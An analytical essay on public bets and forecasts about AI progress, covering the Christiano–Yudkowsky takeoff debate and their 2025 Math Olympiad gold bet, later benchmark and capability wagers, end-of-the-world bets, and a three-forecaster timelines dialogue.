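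They even had trouble agreeing about history. Christiano used a graph drawn in 2014, before AlphaGo, to measure how far DeepMind's Go programs were ahead of the earlier trend. He first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead, but soon raised this to ten in the same conversation, which he admitted was a lot more. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find a measure that produces one. The graph's date partly addresses this, since it can't have been drawn to fit AlphaGo's results. But Christiano's revision shows that even someone who trusts the trend can be unsure how far an event departed from it.

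### Can someone know the destination but not the path?

Yudkowsky also argued that the next few years were the wrong period in which to test his views. He told Christiano that his more confident claims were about what happens once AI begins to "rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence subsides. A rocket's motion is much simpler above the atmosphere, away from wind and drag. Similarly, a mature superintelligence might be easier to predict than the strange, half-finished systems that come before it.

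In physics, the outcome of a process is often easier to predict than its steps. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a cup of hot tea will melt, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, Yudkowsky could be right about the long-run outcome of AI without being able to predict what Codex will earn in 2024, so his reluctance to bet on Codex is not evidence that he is wrong.

But people are confident about the ice because they have seen a lot of ice melt, and because the theory that explains it has passed many other tests. Rocket engineers rely on laws of motion that astronomers had already checked against the planets. Nobody has watched a superintelligence develop, so Yudkowsky relied mainly on the evolution of humans from ancestors they share with chimpanzees. That is a single case, and he and Christiano disagreed about what it showed.

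The argument also defends the wrong claim. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano wrote that his disagreement with people like Yudkowsky was mainly about what happens before superintelligence, not after. Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary economic growth followed by sudden death is about that earlier period. If that period is too chaotic to predict, he should be less sure that growth will stay ordinary during it.

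Cotra asked Christiano and Yudkowsky how long takeoff might last. Yudkowsky had said that AI could go from below human level to far above it in as little as two hours or as much as a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours because he thought an AI that could improve itself that far in two years would come years before one that could do it in two hours, and would reach that level first. He guessed that the time required would halve each year, so it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first but disagreed about the length of the gap. This reduced the disagreement to how quickly the time required would fall, which nobody can measure until AI systems can improve themselves without human help.

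Yudkowsky also used a nuclear pile as an analogy to argue that a small change can have an enormous effect. Each fission in a pile releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions each one causes. If the factor is 0.999, every chain reaction eventually dies out, but at 1.001 the reaction grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky thought AI's ability to improve itself could cross a similar threshold.

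However, someone who understands a pile has plenty of warning before it becomes critical. If a steady source supplies neutrons and the multiplication factor is *k*, the number of neutrons in the pile settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). The source is multiplied by 10 when *k* is 0.9, by 100 when it is 0.99 and by 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team measured this increase while building the first pile in Chicago in 1942, and worked out beforehand which layer of material would make it critical. A sceptic without Fermi's theory could not have made this prediction. So the analogy supports Yudkowsky's claim that the effects could be sudden, but it also suggests that the right theory should predict something distinctive before the threshold.

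Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict whether graphs of AI performance against model size would look unusual as systems approached what Yudkowsky called the real core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether adding transformers had made those graphs jump, and Christiano thought they hadn't jumped much. Yudkowsky then said a world-ending technology might begin without a big jump on existing tasks, and instead improve much faster on tasks few people were paying attention to. That could be true, but he didn't say which tasks to watch.

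They also discussed the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second, his estimate for a humanlike mind, before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano read Moravec's book as pointing to human-level AI in about 2030, which would make him one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about computing power but wrong about nearly everything he inferred from it, because he had left out the algorithms that AI would need and did not know that his theory was missing something. Anyone else who is confident about the long-run outcome of AI could likewise forecast the intermediate steps correctly and still be wrong about where they lead.

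### Who gets credit

Christiano was losing patience for a different reason. In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky had written that people who accept such arguments are the ones surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano replied that anyone who says this must be making some prediction of his own. He could accept that their real disagreement had no observable consequences before the end, but then Yudkowsky should not claim that his own view had predicted events well or Christiano's badly.

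Christiano's reasoning is correct. If two people would have given an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the event isn't evidence for one person's view over the other's. Yudkowsky could say that he and Christiano expect the same things until the end, or that events keep counting against Christiano's view, but not both about the same events. A reader of the September discussions similarly said that Yudkowsky should either stop treating AlphaGo as part of a track record or offer bets on similar developments.

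Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had to meet the same standard, and that it was not enough to say afterwards that GPT-3 had not surprised him. He gave Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because Amodei had clearly predicted them. Yudkowsky also said he considered Christiano more competent than most of the people he had been criticising. This made his original complaint fairer to Christiano but less relevant to their dispute.

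In Yudkowsky's defence, he spent hours looking for earlier points of disagreement and volunteered events that would count against him. Christiano said Yudkowsky was taking part in good faith. A forecaster who expects current trends to continue for now should say so, even if his opponent expects the same, because inventing a disagreement to bet on would make his forecasts worse.

Critics answer that trying to bet earns no credit. They are right if credit means being more likely to be correct about AI, because a forecaster can search sincerely for a bet and still be wrong. Yudkowsky's effort is a reason to think he was not dodging the question, but it can't replace forecasts that came true, and it doesn't support his remark about who gets taken by surprise.

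The November comments eventually led to one bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano later said that he and Yudkowsky had found no clean disagreement that would let Yudkowsky make surprising predictions.

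## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad and how it came out

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been looking for a near-term prediction they disagreed about, and they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants receive gold medals.

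### The terms

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contestants' time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% in their November 2021 exchange. Christiano suggested that he name a higher number if he wanted more credit should an AI win gold, and later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. Both men therefore thought an AI was unlikely to win gold by 2025.

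Christiano at first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and the scores that had earned gold. In some years four complete solutions are enough, and an AI would have four Olympiads to try, one of which might happen to include four problems that suit machines. For instance, a computer can turn many geometry problems into equations and work through calculations that would take a student too long.

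Christiano was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problems, especially those that need an improvised idea. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, the last one on the second day, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this event. Neither man would get credit for a silver or bronze medal, because Christiano thought one much more likely, at perhaps 20%, and Yudkowsky had made no prediction about it.

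### What each outcome would be worth

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. An observer who began undecided between them would end at 67% for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and 52% for Christiano if none did.

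In advance, the bet could be expected to provide even less evidence than these figures suggest, because the more informative outcome was the less likely one. By his own estimate, Christiano had a 92% chance of gaining an eighth of a bit and an 8% chance of losing a whole one, for an expected gain of about 0.04 bits. By Yudkowsky's estimate, his own expected gain was about 0.05 bits. Each man would have needed at least 20 such independent bets to expect a one-bit gain on the other. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better, but that he would take what he could get.

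Christiano's post originally said that someone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if there was none. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and would have used factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano replied that his figures followed from a standard way of weighting experts, but he conceded that they were unreasonable as advice and moved them to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

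The commenter's objection is correct. If a careful person with Christiano's long-run view could as easily have arrived at 20% as at 8%, the view itself implies 14% on average, and a gold favours Yudkowsky's 16% by a factor of only 1.14. A gold is therefore a full bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, but much weaker evidence for the view behind it.

The choice of question also favoured Yudkowsky. Christiano later said that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. This doesn't change the likelihood ratio for the event, but it makes Christiano's error a poor guide to how often he is wrong elsewhere.

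### July 2025

The 2025 Olympiad took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems but produced no solution to the sixth. According to his statement, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs and agreed on 35 points, the threshold for gold.

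On 21 July, Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 within the time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO's coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. But the company noted that the coordinators had checked only the answers, not the system that produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar saying that the IMO could not validate how much computing power the models used or whether people had helped.

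Before the contest, Christiano had explained how he would judge such claims in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. An AI could write many candidate proofs as long as it chose one to submit. He would give no partial credit, so an AI would have to reach the gold threshold with complete solutions. Both systems passed, because their five complete solutions earned 35 points, exactly the threshold. OpenAI's grading was weaker because the company arranged it, but OpenAI published the proofs. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* who had read some of both companies' solutions thought they were complete, though OpenAI's were in strange English.

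The requirement that the AI be built before the contest is harder to check. Christiano took it to mean that the software and computers must already exist, and that someone must have chosen the settings before seeing the problems. A company could not run a hundred systems and report the one that won. Neither company's announcement gives the date it finalized its system or the number of attempts it made. But Christiano had said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the Olympiad and nothing clearly showed that it had adjusted the system after a failure. Both companies announced their results within five days, so they met the requirement by that standard, although nobody outside the companies has verified this.

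In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang used carefully designed prompts to make existing models check and refine their own proofs of the 2025 problems. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest. Nobody registered this procedure in advance, so it could not have won the bet by itself, but their work makes it more plausible that the underlying ability existed by 15 July.

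Two other possible disputes did not affect the result. Yudkowsky had once described his forecast as saying that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, rather than before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given that version 10%, which would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit to about two-thirds of a bit. A gold in July satisfied both versions. The bet also took its conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal that required open-source software and proofs in Lean, a language that computers can check. Yudkowsky had rejected the open-source condition in 2021, and Christiano accepted proofs in ordinary language. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant thought the challenge's committee could relax both conditions too.

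In 2025 neither system solved the hardest problem, which under Christiano's rule was problem 6 because it was combinatorics. The rule had mattered more in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. That year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, so the rule selected problem 3. AlphaProof had also taken days over its answers, so it would have missed the time limit anyway.

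The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) that the result was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. This fairly describes Christiano's view but not the bet. Christiano had given separate probabilities for AI winning gold and for AI solving the hardest problem, while Yudkowsky had given one only for gold. The failure on problem 6 therefore has no likelihood ratio and can't offset the gold.

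Christiano appears to have accepted that he lost. The prediction market, which had stood at 45% a few days before the contest, would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that the market had resolved yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky does not seem to have made a formal statement.

### How much the medal showed

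Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress in AI because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is brutal. The systems solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

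AI had already solved harder problems than the five it solved at the 2025 Olympiad. In May 2025 Google had announced that Gemini solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the US national contest, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 paper therefore had five problems within AI's demonstrated ability, one far beyond it, and none in between. Epoch AI also examined the proofs and found mostly straightforward reasoning. On problem 1, a person can see that removing a line from one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, because each had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

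This argument is convincing about what people learned in July 2025. But Epoch AI was comparing the result with what AI could do that spring, while the bet tested forecasts that Christiano and Yudkowsky had made more than three years earlier. If the medal was unsurprising by July, that is because most of the surprising progress had already happened, with AlphaProof in 2024 and the language models of early 2025. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

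The luck does affect the score. If the paper had contained a second hard problem, the same systems might have solved only four problems. The threshold for gold might have fallen too, since it depends on how the students do, but Christiano could easily have won his eighth of a bit with equally capable AI. In 2022, a former Olympiad medallist had warned him of the opposite risk, that a specialised program might score 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6. In 2025, two systems did score 35 and fail on problem 6, although both were language models rather than specialised programs.

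Yudkowsky's number was also not unusual. One commenter in 2022 said he would take Yudkowsky's side, though probably for different reasons, and that he believed most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. Another commenter gave 30%, explaining only that he had an intuition it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, his forecast beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's.

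If many people who expected gradual progress would also have said 16% or more, the gold is evidence that Christiano underestimated AI at mathematics, but not evidence against gradual progress.

### Timing or abruptness

Christiano had written in 2022 how a gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. His probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. So he expected a gold to change his view of how abrupt takeoff would be at least as much as his view of when transformative AI would arrive. He put the overall chance of a gold at 8%, and together these figures imply that he thought the chance was about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% otherwise.

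His reason was that a gold would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort, and on whether anyone decides to try, than on the steady scaling of machine learning. If so, a determined project might make a sudden leap. But in the same post he listed several parts of his dispute with Yudkowsky that the bet would hardly test. Few people worked on proving theorems, and there was little money in it, so a jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is continuous in crowded and valuable fields. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. He added that he would update less, though he did not say how much less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

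By the time of the gold-medal result in 2025, AI mathematics was no longer a neglected field and publicly reported scores had been rising, which further weakens his reason.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Time taken | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two to three days | Mathematicians, for DeepMind |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Contest limit | Three former medallists |
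| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Contest limit | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Within a set limit | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Within a set limit | IMO organisers, according to the company |

Solving one more problem each year looks like gradual progress, though the exams differed in difficulty and people had to translate the problems into a formal language for the 2024 systems. Two leading companies also reached the same score in the same week, and Epoch AI notes that a smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems. Gradualists expect competitors to advance together like this. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had got the company's result from a research idea few people believed in, which is closer to what Christiano thought a gold medal would show.

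The gold came sooner than Christiano expected, but after a visible build-up. This is reasonable evidence for earlier AI and only weak evidence for an abrupt takeoff. After the result, one commenter suggested that people had conflated the timing of AI with the speed of takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both late AI and a smooth takeoff.

The 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai, fell outside the bet but bears on Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, each claimed a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions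 to the organisers for grading and nobody had intervened during the test. The Straits Times quotes no IMO official confirming either company's score.

The investor Deedy Das separately reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents graded that test, and only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu results went through the IMO's official process.

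A perfect score includes solving the hardest problem, however that problem is chosen. If the 2026 scores are right, AI solved the hardest problem one year after the deadline in Christiano's forecast, which gave a 4% chance of this happening by 2025.

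## Public wagers with written terms

Christiano had wanted more bets than the single one on the Olympiad. Two months after he published the terms of that bet, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, offered a wager in which the same gold medal was one of seven conditions. They made the offer in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), a response to a forum post that gave AI more than a 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. They thought that estimate was strongly overstated.

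### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that AI would reach no more than one of their seven milestones. Tomás B., a forum user, bet $500 against their $500 that it would reach at least two by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 that it would do so by the start of 2030. Barnett later reviewed the list and explained what he had got wrong.

| Milestone | Barnett's later opinion |
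|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of rented hardware | The existing trend would easily reach this |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
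| Gold at the Olympiad, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at nearly human speed | He still expected to be right |
| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH. When Google reported a large improvement on it, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only simple calculation. The previous record, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had tried the same training on a larger model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the latter being exactly what he needed to break even at three-to-one odds.

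Barnett conceded in March 2023, although he did not think he had strictly lost yet, and Besiroglu followed in December. The other side would win if AI met two of the conditions. Three years after the offer, one reader found that AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions but not the dishwasher or Tesla conditions. The remaining condition concerns training runs, and companies rarely publish the figures, so judging whether any run has met it depends on outside estimates.

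The detailed terms prevented some arguments. When the British government announced a £900 million computing plan, a reader suggested that this might meet the $1 billion condition. Barnett could point out that the condition concerned the cost of a training run, not of the hardware. But he said he was considering paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory.

Few people had taken the bet, and the odds offer a more ordinary explanation than one reader's suggestion that those who predicted early AGI might not really believe it. Someone betting on 2030 needed to be more than 75% sure that AI would reach two milestones, while the post that started the argument put the chance of dangerous AI at only a little over 30%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.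 That is true, but the higher figure could still be below 75%. Even someone certain to win would have earned only a third of the stake over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, and might have had little use for the money after AGI arrived.

Another reader argued that Barnett should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029 because he had lost the bet, but Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he leaned weakly towards expecting transformative AI before 2039, assuming no catastrophe or coordinated delay. By 2025 he expected it in 10 to 15 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

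Barnett had already said in 2022, before the outcome was known, that there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. He chose benchmarks because he considered them neutral between takeoff views, since people who expect a fast takeoff also expect high scores before AGI. This made the bet acceptable to both sides, but it also put the likelihood ratio between fast and gradual takeoff close to 1, so the result would be weak evidence about takeoff whichever side won.

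### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet on a harder list of tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027.

Four of the tasks are things they might expect of an ordinary adult:

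- follow the plot, characters and jokes of a new film and summarise it without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it

Two tasks require an expert's ability. AI must write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limits of human ability. AI must write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

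If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about money would need to be 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But each man has promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities. That makes the odds a less reliable guide to Brundage's confidence. Marcus asked readers not to infer his probability from the odds.

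This bet could still be much more informative than the one on the Olympiad. If Brundage puts the probability of success at 91% and Marcus puts it at 20%, success would multiply the odds in Brundage's favour by about 4.5, and failure would multiply the odds in Marcus's favour by about 9. The corresponding factors for the Olympiad were 2 and 1.1.

Brundage can lose only two tasks, so he must win at least one of the three that are hardest to judge, which involve books, screenplays and scientific discoveries. The judges, whom the two men must agree on, may also count a task that no AI has done if they think one could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This protects Brundage if no company attempts a task, but it requires the judges to estimate the result of work nobody has done. The mathematics task is more exact. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised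 concerns about it, the two men proposed a test in which the AI must correctly convert all of 20 papers from different fields.

The bet remains open in October 2026 and has no official score, because its terms don't provide for an interim count. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. That forecast predates the Olympiad golds and is too old to show who is ahead now. Forecasters on the same site gave a 99% chance to AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance to AI converting arbitrary proofs. They seem to have doubted the deadline, the creative tasks or both, rather than the whole list.

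Several of the tasks test reliability as well as timing. An AI fails if its otherwise excellent legal brief cites one invented case. These tests are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because firms are slow to adopt systems that make occasional serious errors. They are less relevant to the dispute over takeoff, since AI could reach eight tasks through either steady improvement or a sudden jump in the last month of 2027.

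### Betting on the end of the world

Unlike these bets, a bet that AI will kill everyone would require the winner to collect money after a catastrophe. Christiano and Yudkowsky had put off this problem in 2021. According to *[link] Betting on bad futures*, the economist Garett Jones had already proposed a solution in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist immediately, and the pessimist repays the money with a premium if the world survives.

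In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

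The premium works out as an interest rate. Money that doubles over 13 years grows each year by

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

above inflation. Caplan himself called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would stay below 5.5%, since above that level he could double his money without Yudkowsky. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. If the world ends, nobody has to repay a mortgage either.

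Sumner's objection is strong. If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would need to put the chance of the world ending above 50% for the bet to make sense. If he discounted future money by 2% a year, 35% would be enough, and at 5.5% any chance above zero would do. So an outsider who knows the terms but not how much Yudkowsky wanted the cash can infer almost nothing about his forecast. If a bank would lend to him at 3% above inflation, he should prefer the bank loan however likely he thinks doom is, because the end of the world would cancel either debt.

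Yudkowsky asked for the wager as a joke about using Caplan's betting luck to help humanity. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two in 2016 for several thousand dollars each, including one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky warned that the wager did not necessarily reflect a strong opinion.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) repeated the arrangement with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. Doubling in under four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Accepting that rate is better evidence of belief, because fewer people would borrow at it for other reasons, but access to credit still matters. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which concerns an earlier bet of this type, a person considering the pessimist's side was asked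 why he didn't take out a loan instead. He said he could get only loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

Caplan says that believers in AI doom would borrow massively to enjoy the time left if they took their view seriously, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair criticism of people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who sees a 20% chance of doom within four years would expect a 10% loan to cost him about 4% a year on average. That is a reason to borrow a little more than usual, but he also has an 80% chance of having to repay everything.

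Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would rise if people expected transformative AI soon, whether or not they expected it to be safe. If so, Caplan could not separate his bet on interest rates from a bet on AI as cleanly as his remark suggests. But a rise would not show whether lenders feared extinction or expected to be rich. The wager's outcome will provide little evidence. If Yudkowsky had given doom by 2030 a 30% chance and Caplan none, survival would multiply the odds in Caplan's favour by only about 1.4, and it would show nothing about how fast takeoff will be.

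### What would change three forecasters' minds

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought together three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasting. *AI Timelines* records their estimates of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The medians were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra, and 40 for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on models that predict AI progress mainly from computing power. Erdil said he would roughly agree with Cotra if such models were right, but he thought there was only a 50% chance that they were.

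Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo had no money at stake and spent much of the time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Erdil's crux was transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. He said he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if, in 2025, he saw an AI that had learned to play platform and adventure games become decent at its first shooting game after an hour of practice. Cotra would also have moved that way, although she thought developers could automate AI research without such transfer by training systems directly on research tasks. Kokotajlo did not consider transfer a crux. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, he said he would admit to being totally wrong about something if AI made no progress on long-term memory and exploratory work within four years.

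Kokotajlo also sketched six stages leading to superintelligence, and each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events reached a given stage on schedule.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer, early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent, late 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
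| 3. A larger model that plays some new games decently, early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions use AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers reportedly double their output, late 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its own company, early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI, late 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three forecasters disagreed less about the evidence than their percentages suggest. Between the starting point and stage 4, the odds rise by a factor of 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and about 7 for Erdil. Their forecasts stayed far apart because they had started far apart. Stage 5, however, multiplies Erdil's odds by 44 and the others' by about 2. Erdil had read stage 5 as meaning that AI could run the whole laboratory. He said he might move slightly or not at all if it could do only the research.

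Kokotajlo later judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months late, though he added that on one reading this would not happen until the last quarter of 2026. He had never meant the scenario as his median forecast, which was about a year slower. The delay leaves less time before 2027, so readers cannot infer the forecasters' present views from the table alone. Erdil had warned that the stages were so vague that it would be hard to judge whether they had happened.

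Some of Erdil's other expectations proved too slow. In his median future, AI might win Olympiad gold in five years, but it took less than two. He also thought that in ten years a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year. A commenter in early 2025 noted that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and that industry revenue was tripling annually, which would bring it to around $30 billion in 2026.

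Erdil found the point about revenue particularly striking and shortened his median from 40 years to 30. He said progress in reasoning had accelerated and AI was more useful than he had expected, but its ability to act independently and stay coherent over long tasks had stayed fairly close to trend. None of the three mentioned a demonstration of the transfer he had named as his crux, so he made this modest change because of other evidence. Kokotajlo kept his median for AGI at 2027.

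Cotra's view shifted further. She had expected AI agents to need until 2026 to master a new set of benchmarks with tasks of up to a few hours, but they were progressing almost twice as fast. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, and no such product had appeared. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if both had happened.

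Their exchange about assistants addressed the question of abruptness more directly than any of the wagers did. Cotra said that most people expect a technology to be slightly useful to them, and then very useful, long before it becomes powerful enough to kill them. Someone who believes this should treat the lack of a useful assistant as evidence against superintelligence by 2027. Kokotajlo gave it little weight because he expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence.

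After the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a possible bet over dinner. Kokotajlo has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed within four years, and reported that Erdil thought they probably would not within 15 years. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if not, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. The prediction, due in late 2027, is a good test, but only between views that expect AI early and views that expect it late.

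### What written terms could settle

Barnett and Besiroglu publicly admitted defeat long before the deadline because the written terms kept them from reinterpreting their claims. But having written terms did not make the claims good measures of AI. Barnett had specified how to adjust cloud-computing prices for inflation before he had looked properly at the mathematics problems.

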